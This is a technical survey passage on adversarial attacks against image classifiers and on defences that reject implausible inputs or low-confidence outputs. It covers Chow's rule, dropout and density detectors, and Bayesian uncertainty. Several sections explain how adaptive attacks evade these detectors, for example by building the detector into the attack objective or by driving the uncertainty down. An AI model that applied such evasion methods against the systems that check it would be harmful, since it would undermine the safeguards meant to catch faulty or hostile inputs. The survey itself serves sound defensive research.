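# Rejecting implausible inputs and outputs as a defence against adversarial attacks on neural networks

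## Small-change attacks and the option to reject

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. The input is usually an image. For example, an attacker might change every pixel in a picture of a truck by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the network then labels it a frog. Many defences try to make the network label such inputs correctly. Others are less ambitious and allow the system to return "no answer" instead of a label, which researchers call the reject option, or abstention.

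A system with a reject option answers only if the input and the predicted answer are both plausible and some measure of uncertainty stays within a limit. Input plausibility is how well the input fits the training data, whatever label the system gives it. Output plausibility is how well the predicted answer fits the input, its context or known facts about the world.

The option to reject is much older than small-change attacks. Chow published the best rule for using it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), when nobody was choosing inputs to fool the machine. Most of the difficulty in this subject comes from adding an attacker to Chow's problem.

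### How an attacker finds a wrong answer

A classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ numbers called logits, $Z_1(x), \dots, Z_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

People read $F_i(x)$ as the probability that input $x$ belongs to class $i$. The network's label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, so the confidence is 0.94. The formula does not guarantee that answers with confidence 0.94 are right 94% of the time.

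Training changes the network's weights to lower a loss $L$, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. The calculus used to find how each weight affects the loss can also be used to find how each pixel affects it. An attacker with a copy of the network can therefore keep the weights fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss. The attacker is limited by the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest allowed change under a stated distance. Under the $L_\infty$ distance, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed.

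*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can be enough. If a score $w^\top x$ has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values. With $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, changing one value moves the score by 0.001 on average, and changing all of them moves it by about 3. Real networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. A single step along the sign of the gradient of the loss $L$, $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, is therefore a workable attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised one network's error rate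 to 87.15%, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Projected gradient descent repeats the step. The attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size $\alpha$, and pulls the result back whenever it strays outside:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the pulling back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. These results are evidence about typical behaviour but not a proof, since an isolated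 point with a much higher loss could still exist.

The same work put the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

by alternating. Each step first attacks the current batch of training images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked copies. The next step needs fresh attacks because the network has changed. At a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, the trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so robustness had a price even before anyone attacked. These are early figures. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, put the best result at about 79%,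 for half that budget and without extra training data, and described adversarial training as the only empirical defence to have stood the test of time.

Adversarial training has two weaknesses that make rejection attractive. First, it protects against little beyond the attacks used in training. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) observed in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that adversarial examples often lie just beyond the perturbation limit used in training, or within a limit measured by a different distance. Second, the network can still be confident when it is wrong. In an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%.

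### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and a rejection costs $c$. Let $p_i(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $i$. Answering "class $i$" is wrong with probability $1 - p_i(x)$, so that is also its expected cost. The cheapest answer is the most probable class, at a cost of $1 - \max_i p_i(x)$. Rejecting costs $c$ regardless. The system should therefore reject exactly when

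$$1 - \max_i p_i(x) > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \max_i p_i(x) < 1 - c.$$

The total expected loss is an average over inputs, so making the choice with the lower expected loss at each input also minimises the total. If the two choices have equal expected loss, either can be made.

With $c = 0.1$, a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, and the rejection threshold is 0.9. If the best class has probability 0.85 for each of a hundred inputs, answering them all produces about 15 errors, for a total penalty of 15. Rejecting them all gives a penalty of 10, so the system should reject. At probability 0.95, answering gives a penalty of about 5, so the system should answer. Rejection is never worthwhile if $c$ is too high. With two classes the limit is 0.5, because the more probable class always has probability of at least 0.5.

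Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, derives the same threshold from the error and rejection rates that a user sees. Suppose the system accepts inputs whose error probability is at most $t$. If $t$ rises a little, each newly accepted input adds about $t$ to the expected errors and saves the rejection cost $c$, so raising $t$ helps only until $t = c$. Users who cannot specify a cost may prefer to fix the error rate among accepted answers, or the share of inputs that must get an answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which gives the best available answer unless its expected cost exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input. They differ only in how the threshold is found, which in practice usually means choosing it on held-out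 data.

The derivation assumes that the true probabilities $p_i(x)$ are known. A real system uses the network's softmax outputs instead, and Dalitz notes that Chow's single threshold can stop being optimal when the probabilities are estimates. This is a minor problem with ordinary inputs but a much worse one with an attacker, who can choose inputs on which the estimates are badly wrong. The wrong labels in the 2014 CIFAR-10 experiment had an average confidence of 96.6%, so most would have passed a threshold of 0.9.

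An attacker can even aim for the threshold. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used an attack that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c'\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big),$$

where $x'$ is the altered image, $t$ is now the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $c'$ balances the two terms. The first term keeps the change small. The second keeps falling until the logit of class $t$ leads every other logit by $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ buys confidence. With ten classes, a lead of 4.4 guarantees a softmax value of at least 0.9, which is all that Chow's rule asks for at $c = 0.1$.

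### Between the classes, or outside all of them

Chow assumed that every input belongs to one of the known classes, so the only reason to reject was doubt about which one, as with a scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9. Dubuisson and Masson, in 1993 work described by Dalitz, called this ambiguity rejection and distinguished it from distance rejection, which applies when an input is so far from the training examples that it probably belongs to none of the classes. A digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe still outputs ten probabilities that sum to one, with none assigned to "not a digit". Adding an eleventh class does not straightforwardly solve this, because nobody has a representative sample of everything that is not a digit.

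Dubuisson and Masson's test ignores the class probabilities. It takes the average distance from the input to its $k$ nearest training examples $y_1, \dots, y_k$,

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x, y_j),$$

and rejects when $g(x)$ is too large. Later authors often call this novelty rejection. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that most classifiers of the usual kind, ordinary neural networks included, model only the relation between inputs and labels. They carry no estimate of how common an input is, and so they support ambiguity rejection alone.

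The same survey lists adversarial examples among the novel inputs, which is reasonable but a little awkward, because an adversarial example by construction lies within $\varepsilon$ of an ordinary image. If the same distance measures both the size of the attack and how far an input is from its neighbours, the attack can raise $g(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, because no distance $d(x, y_j)$ can grow by more than that. Ordinary images differ from their neighbours by far more than an imperceptible change, so a distance test on raw pixels will catch the shoe but miss the attacked digit. Treating attacks as novelties requires measuring distance somewhere else, for instance in the network's internal features, or fitting a density model that scores how probable an input is.

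In the most common type of network, confidence eventually rises, rather than falls, as inputs move far from the training data, so Chow's rule can't be relied on to catch the shoe. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from the ReLU function, $\max(0, t)$, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

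A ReLU network cuts the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and inside each region its logits are a linear function plus a constant, $Z(x) = Vx + a$. The regions are convex and finite in number, so when almost any input $x$ is scaled up to $\alpha x$, it stays in a single region from some $\alpha$ onward. There each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$, at a rate $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ set by its row of $V$. Unless two rows are identical, one class almost always has the highest rate, and the gap between its logit and the others grows without limit. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the confidence tends to 1. If two classes have rates 2 and 1 and no constants, the confidence at scale $\alpha$ is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$. Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common way to correct overconfidence,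 only increases the scale at which the confidence gets close to 1.

The theorem needs room to run off to infinity, and pixel values are bounded, so it does not apply directly to images. The experiments suggest that the problem survives anyway. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured its average confidence on several kinds of input:

| Input to the CIFAR-10 network | Average confidence | Share accepted when 95% of CIFAR-10 test images pass |
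|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 95% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0.800 | 78.3% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 1.000 | 100% |

The network was more confident on noise than on images of house numbers. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the valid images also accepted about four in five of the images that belonged to no class, and a modest attack on the noise removed even that small ability to tell them apart. The problem is partly due to the architecture, since the same paper proved that networks built from bell-shaped functions around the training points approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

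So a system needs a second score to make both kinds of rejection. The forecaster in *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) first tests how far the input lies from the training data, then tests the forecast's uncertainty only if the input passes.

### Counting errors when the system may decline

A system that rejects every input gives no wrong answers, so the error rate among accepted answers is meaningless by itself. The false rejection rate is the share of correctly classified, unattacked inputs that the system rejects. Stutz and colleagues fix this rate before they look at any attack, setting the confidence threshold so that at most 1% of correctly classified clean images fall below it. Papers differ on which inputs count as positive. Stutz and colleagues call clean images "positives" and describe their setting as a 99% true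 positive rate, whereas Carlini and Wagner call a flagged natural image a "false positive".

Robust error with rejection puts clean mistakes, false rejections and successful attacks into one number. In Tramèr's definition, with $f$ for the whole system, $\bot$ for "no answer", $d$ for the stated distance and $\hat{x}$ for the attacked version of $x$,

$$R^{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{ f(x) \ne y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\big\}\Big].$$

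The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An input counts as a failure if the system gets the clean version wrong or rejects it, or if any change within the budget produces a wrong answer that the system accepts. Rejecting an attacked input counts as a success.

Suppose a network correctly labels 940 of 1,000 test images. If the system rejects 47 of those 940, its false rejection rate is 5%. It then has 107 clean failures, which are the 60 wrong labels (rejected or not) and the 47 false rejections. If attacks make the system accept a wrong label on 243 of the remaining 893 images, the robust error with rejection is 350 in 1,000, or 35%. Clean rejections count as errors so that a system that rejects everything has a robust error of 100%.

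The maximum in the formula ranges over every allowed change, and nobody can search them all. Experimenters report the failures that their attacks found, so the measured figure is a lower bound on the true one. How good a bound depends on what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the underlying network.
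- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and how its makers trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks that, and hopes the results carry over, as they often do between networks.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters too, and can search for an input that fools the network and passes the detector at the same time.

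An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence, including its rejection test, so it requires at least knowledge of the design. Carlini and Wagner retested a detector by Grosse and colleagues, who had trained a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. The detector flagged 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it, but when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the defended network, it succeeded every time. The average change to the image grew by about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26 in $L_2$ distance.

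A similar detector by Gong and colleagues was a separate network, which takes slightly more work to attack. Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function, with an extra output that was larger than all the others whenever the detector flagged the input, and attacked it as an ordinary classifier. This attack also succeeded every time, at an average distance of 2.31. They kept the extra output on the same scale as the other logits because the search for a small change works badly when the loss varies over several orders of magnitude. In their experience, the most obvious loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was.

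## Detecting attacks by dropout uncertainty and feature density

The detectors of Grosse and Gong learned from examples of attacks. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, started instead from a guess about where attacked images lie. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel settings, a part that researchers call the data manifold. An attack changes the network's label without changing anything that matters to a person, so Feinman and colleagues assumed that it must push the image off the manifold. The network has had no training examples there, so its answers ought to be uncertain. If that is right, attacks can be detected whichever method the attacker uses.

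### Two scores for each image

The first score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at every step, so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally leave all the units on once training ends. Feinman and colleagues kept dropout running and passed each image through the network $T = 50$ times, with a new random selection each time. If $q_r$ is the list of class probabilities from pass $r$, and $\bar q$ is the average of these lists, the uncertainty score is

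$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T}\|q_r\|_2^2 \;-\; \|\bar q\|_2^2,$$

which is the variance of each class's probability, added up over the classes. Suppose there are two classes and every pass gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Then $U = 0$. If half the passes give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.5 and 0.5, the average is still 0.7 and 0.3, but $U = 0.08$. A threshold on the average confidence would treat the two images alike.

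The score has some theoretical basis in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of one fixed setting. The distribution gives higher probability to settings that fit the training data. Gal and Ghahramani had shown that training with dropout approximates such a network, so each dropout pass is roughly equivalent to running the network with weights drawn from the distribution. The passes give similar outputs when the training data are sufficient to determine the answer.

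The second score is a density. Let $\phi(x)$ be the values in the network's last hidden layer, $t$ the class that the network predicts, and $X_t$ the training images of that class. Then

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each training image contributes a bell-shaped bump of width $\sigma$, and the score is high where many bumps overlap. Feinman and colleagues tuned the width because narrow bumps leave gaps between the training images and wide ones hide differences in density. They measured distance in the hidden layer rather than in raw pixels, since a tiny change in pixels can change the features a lot. The score also partly tests whether the output is plausible, because if the network labels a truck as a frog, the test compares the truck with training images of frogs.

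The density score should detect an attacked image that is still far from the training images of its new class. It will miss an image that is close to them, but Feinman and colleagues hoped that the dropout score would detect it. They put both scores on a common scale and combined them by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the scores into a probability of attack. To fit the weights, they attacked every correctly classified training image with four methods. The weights therefore depend on the attacks used, although neither score is specific to a particular attack.

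They then tried every rejection threshold and reported the area under the resulting curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked image gets a higher score than a random unattacked one. Guessing would give 50%. Some of the unattacked images had random noise of the same size as the attacks, so the detector could not succeed just by noticing a disturbance. The AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on photographs of house numbers. These are good figures, but an AUC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how many attacks the detector would catch at an acceptable false rejection rate.

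One of their results also fits badly with the theory. They used an early relative of projected gradient descent in two versions, one that stopped as soon as the label changed and one that continued long afterwards. On CIFAR-10, the first version raised the dropout uncertainty of 83.4% of images. The second raised it for only 4.0%, so nearly all the attacked images had lower uncertainty than the originals. Continuing the attack was enough to lower the uncertainty, although nobody had designed it to do so. The combined detector still worked because the density fell for 98.8% of these images.

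### Putting the detector into the attack

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, counting Feinman's two scores as separate detectors. They did not test the two scores combined, so their results do not directly show how much harder it would be to beat both at once.

On CIFAR-10 the density score failed even against an attacker who did not know about it. The attacked image had a higher density than the original in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite using an attack from the same family, with the density falling for 92.4% of images. The most likely reason is the size of the change. They had used the $L_0$ version, which changes a few pixels by a large amount, and its changes averaged 2.70 in $L_2$ distance, while the $L_2$ version succeeds with changes of only about 0.2.

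The density score did detect the unaware attacker on MNIST, so Carlini and Wagner added it to the objective:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c'\Big(\ell(x') + \max\big(-\log \hat K(x') - m,\; 0\big)\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the earlier term, which falls until the wrong class has the lead that the attacker wants, and $m$ is the median of $-\log \hat K$ over the training images. The new term reaches zero once the attacked image has a higher density than half of the training images, and no sensible threshold would reject an image that dense. They ran the search in two stages, first fooling the classifier and then raising the density of the resulting image, because the two stages needed different values of $c'$. To save time, they computed the density from 100 random training images. The attack worked, though the average change to the image rose from 2.05 to 3.81. It worked equally well when the attacker had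 only 5% of the training data and none of the images that the defender used.

The dropout score was harder to beat. It caught 75% of attacks that did not take it into account on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. In their first attempt to evade it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function, as they had done with Gong's detector, but the defence still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. The uncertainty score depends on softmax probabilities instead of logits, which brought back the problem of scale that they had avoided before.

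Their second attempt left the uncertainty score out altogether. They drew several copies of the network, each with its own fixed selection of units switched off, and searched for one image that all the copies would mislabel in the same way:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z^{(j)}_i(x') - Z^{(j)}_t(x'),\, -\kappa\Big)$$

The superscript $(j)$ marks the logits of copy $j$. If enough copies give the label $t$, a newly drawn copy very probably will too, and the variance across passes is low when they all agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

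| Detector | Average $L_2$ change needed on MNIST | Average $L_2$ change needed on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | about 0.2 |
| Feature density | 3.81 | no adaptation needed |
| Dropout uncertainty | 3.68 | 1.1 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads the change evenly over them, dropout raises the change per pixel on MNIST from about 19 brightness levels out of 255 to about 34, which a person can begin to notice. On CIFAR-10, the change rises from about one level to five. This is a much larger proportional increase, but the picture still looks untouched.

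Dropout resisted attacks best because it removes most of the benefit of knowing the weights. Fooling nearly every random version of a network is much like fooling a network the attacker has never seen, and on CIFAR-10, attacks that transfer to unseen networks need about four times the usual change. However, images that beat the dropout test also tend to fool other networks. On MNIST, 90% of them fooled a second dropout network trained on different data, and 98% did when the average change rose to 4.23.

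Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner described dropout as the only detector they had not completely broken, and considered randomisation the most promising direction for later work.

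### Deep neural rejection

Later researchers developed both of Feinman's ideas. *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (Sotgiu et al., 2020) extended the density test to several layers. A slightly altered image may look typical of the wrong class by the last layer but still have unusual features in earlier layers.

Their system takes the features from three layers and trains a support vector machine on each. Each machine scores an input by a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions centred on training examples, the same functions as in Feinman's density. A fourth machine of the same type combines the three sets of scores into one final score per class, $s_1, \dots, s_K$. The system outputs the highest-scoring class if its score exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and otherwise rejects the input. Because the bell-shaped functions shrink with distance from their centres, inputs unlike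 any training example get low scores for every class. Unlike Feinman's logistic regression, the system needs no attacked images for training.

Sotgiu and colleagues set $\theta$ so that the system rejected 10% of unattacked images. They also plotted accuracy under attack against the false rejection rate, with a separate curve for each size of attack, counting rejected attacks as correct. Lowering the threshold rejects fewer unattacked images but lets more attacks through, and the curves show how many more unattacked images must be rejected for a given gain in robustness. At the 10% setting, the system did better under attack than an undefended network and slightly better than an older version that used only the last layer. It caught small changes more reliably than large ones, because a large enough change moved the image in among the training examples of the wrong class.

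The attack behind the curves did take the defence into account. It lowered the score of the true class $y$ and raised that of its strongest rival, and it left the rejection class out of the contest:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; s_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} s_j(x')$$

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Sotgiu, 2021) re-examined the evaluation on 100 test images and found that the attack was still too weak. The original attack left 75% of the images safe, but it had not converged on any of them when its steps ran out. It also failed on all ten images tested with no limit on the size of the change. Without a limit, an attacker can replace the image with a picture of something else, so these failures must have come from the search. With more steps and an objective that steered away from the rejection class, the attack left only 3% of the images safe.

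The bell-shaped functions contributed to the false impression. Far from the training data, all the class scores are low and nearly equal. Pintor and colleagues found that this weakened one standard automated attack, which reduced the figure only to 20%. The same flatness lets the system reject strange inputs, so a defence of this kind will tend to look stronger than it is unless the attacker avoids the flat regions.

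### Two kinds of uncertainty

Carlini and Wagner beat the dropout score by making the passes agree. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, worked out what disagreement between passes measures. They used entropy, $H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all the classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

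$$\underbrace{H(\bar q)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=1}^{T} H(q_r)}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy is high when each pass spreads its probability over several classes, as with a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. More training data would not reduce it, because the image itself is ambiguous. The mutual information is high when each pass gives one class a high probability but the class differs between passes. It measures how much the true label would reveal about the weights, so it should be high where training data are lacking.

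With two classes again, if every pass gives 0.5 and 0.5, the predictive entropy is 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and the mutual information is zero. If half the passes give 0.99 and 0.01 and the other half give the reverse, the predictive entropy is still 0.69, but the mutual information is 0.64. Smith and Gal argued that only the second case should suggest an attack, and that a detector based on predictive entropy would raise false alarms over ambiguous images. The distinction is close to the older one between ambiguity rejection and distance rejection. Smith and Gal also showed why Feinman's variance score, $U(x)$, had worked as well as it did. Replacing $\log q$ with its simplest approximation, $q - 1$, turns the mutual information into exactly $U(x)$.

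Smith and Gal pointed out that, by the same equation, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because expected entropy cannot be negative. Suppose there are ten classes and an attacker raises the average probability of the wrong class to 0.99. The predictive entropy is then at most 0.08, and so is the mutual information, against a possible maximum of 2.3. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction confident enough therefore keeps both measures low without having to target either separately.

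Whether such confident wrong answers exist depends on the network. To look for them, Smith and Gal trained a second network to compress MNIST digits to points on a plane and to turn any point on the plane back into an image. They then mapped the classifier's uncertainty over the plane. The map looked sensible near the real digits, but further out it had holes where the classifier confidently labelled meaningless shapes, such as a blob it called a 2. They attributed the holes to the dropout approximation, which explores only the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights, although many different settings can fit the training data. Averaging over several dropout networks with different random starting weights filled in some of the holes.

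Smith and Gal also tested detection on photographs of cats and dogs, but their code was faulty. They reported an AUC of about 0.73 for mutual information against an iterative attack, and 0.07 for predictive entropy, which is far worse than guessing. This seemed to be good evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) identified three faults in the code. Information leaked between the images in a batch, the noisy comparison images were cropped wrongly, and the softmax function was applied twice. With the faults corrected, neither measure detected attacks better than chance.

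### Bayesian networks under attack

If dropout fails because it approximates the distribution over weights badly, a better approximation might succeed. Gal and Smith (2018) had given this idea theoretical support by proving that an idealised model satisfying two conditions can have no adversarial examples, and that an idealised Bayesian network satisfies both. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) reported encouraging experiments, in which several kinds of Bayesian network were uncertain about attacked images, much as they were about random noise.

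Feng and colleagues doubted the experiments because Rawat's group had relied on the weak single-step attack, and other papers had used stronger attacks but made mistakes in the code. In one case, a Bayesian digit classifier's published accuracy under a 40-step attack was 97.0%, which fell to 2.2% after corrections. The code applied softmax twice here too. A second softmax over ten class probabilities cannot return more than 0.23, so it flattens the loss that the attacker tries to increase. The code also averaged the gradients of many sampled networks, although taking the gradient of the loss on their averaged prediction gives a stronger attack. Finally, very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero.

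Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on four ways of approximating the distribution over weights. The most accurate is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings from the exact distribution if it runs for long enough. It needs so much computation that they could use it only on a network of about 100,000 weights. The others were dropout and two forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the true one.

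Their main attack pushes the image away from the network's original answer for 40 steps, then lowers the predictive entropy for another 40 while keeping the image within the perturbation budget around the original. They mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected them starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the network gets all the clean images right and all the attacked ones wrong, perfect detection gives 87.5%, random rejection gives 50%, and rejecting every clean image first gives 12.5%.

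| Approximation | MNIST | FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Variational, over weights | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Variational, over functions | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Ten of the eleven tested combinations did worse than random rejection because the uncertainty score led the system to discard clean images and keep attacked ones. This happened even without the second stage of the attack. Under ordinary projected gradient descent, which ignores uncertainty, dropout scored 24.6% on MNIST and 22.9% on CIFAR-10. Under the single-step attack, the four methods scored between 75% and 89% on MNIST, which partly explains the early optimism.

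The exception is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, at 60.2%. Some signal seems to survive there, and it is at least suggestive that this method, the most faithful approximation, did best on both datasets where Feng and colleagues could test it. But it fell below chance on pictures of clothes, and its accuracy under attack was as low as that of the other methods. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns an idealised network. It is not known whether Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would do better in a large network, because it needs a supercomputer.

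### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

In the experiments so far, the attacker wanted a wrong label and needed low uncertainty only to get it accepted. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes two attacks that target the uncertainty itself. An overconfidence attack changes the input within the perturbation budget to make the uncertainty as low as possible, while an underconfidence attack makes it as high as possible so that the system rejects good inputs.

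Overconfidence attacks also undermine the rejection of inputs that belong to no class. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, which the network should reject. Before any attack, ranking the images by uncertainty gave an average accuracy of about 79%. After small changes to only the house numbers, this fell to about 15%, close to the minimum of 12.5%, because the system now accepted the house numbers and rejected the CIFAR-10 images.

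Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a general method for pushing a Bayesian model's prediction towards any distribution that the attacker chooses. To raise the uncertainty, the attacker picks a target that gives every class the same probability. To remove it, the target gives all the probability to one class $t$. The method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and for this second target the divergence is simply

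$$-\log \bar q_t(x').$$

Minimising it raises the average probability of class $t$, as an ordinary targeted attack also does.

On a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST, attacks easily raised the entropy of digits. Lowering the entropy of images of letters, which the network should have been uncertain about, took larger changes, but changes with an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.5 nearly removed the difference in entropy between letters and digits. In a separate test on a model that predicts wine quality, an attacker who had the training data but did not know the network's architecture shifted the average prediction almost as well as one with full knowledge of the model.

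High uncertainty therefore helps detect mainly weak attacks, those that take a single step or stop as soon as the label changes. A stronger attack keeps raising the probability of the wrong class, which usually lowers the uncertainty as well. The defender can still force the attacker to change the image more. Carlini and Wagner measured a fivefold increase in the size of the change on CIFAR-10, but the change was only about one brightness level to begin with.

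Recent defences account for attacks during training instead of assuming that the network's uncertainty estimates will be reliable. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) lists only one earlier defence against attacks on uncertainty estimates. The main component of that defence is adversarial training on examples chosen to make the network's confidence as misleading as possible. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, model the attacker as a probability distribution over possible changes to each input, and learn the network's weights on the assumption that the label depends on the changed input. Their method reduces to ordinary adversarial training if the attacker always makes the same worst-case change and the network has a single setting of its weights.

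## Generative classifiers that test both the input and the predicted label

Feinman's density score used features from a network that had learned only to tell the classes apart. A generative classifier learns what the images of each class look like, and uses the same model both to choose a label and to judge whether the image is plausible. For each class $y$ it models $p(x \mid y)$, the probability density of image $x$ among images of that class. Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities:

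$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')$$

Here $p(y)$ is how common the class is, and $p(x)$ is the density of the image over all classes. An ordinary (discriminative) classifier models only $p(y \mid x)$.

Suppose there are two equally common classes, and an image has log-likelihoods $\log p(x \mid y)$ of −100 and −105. The first class then has probability $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or 99.3%. An image with log-likelihoods of −900 and −905 gets the same class probabilities, because only the difference of 5 matters, so Chow's rule would treat the two images alike. But $\log p(x)$ is about −100.7 for the first image and −900.7 for the second. If nearly all the training images have $\log p(x)$ above −200, a threshold at −200 accepts the first image and rejects the second.

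### Deep Bayes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers of this kind, which they called deep Bayes, from variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder summarises each image in a short list of hidden numbers $z$, the code, and has a decoder network that gives the density of an image for a given code. The density of an image with a label is an average over all possible codes, but almost all of them would produce images nothing like $x$. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes codes that could have produced $x$ if its label were $y$. If $q(z \mid x, y)$ is the distribution of these proposals, and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are codes drawn from it, then

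$$p(x, y) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x, z_k, y)}{q(z_k \mid x, y)}.$$

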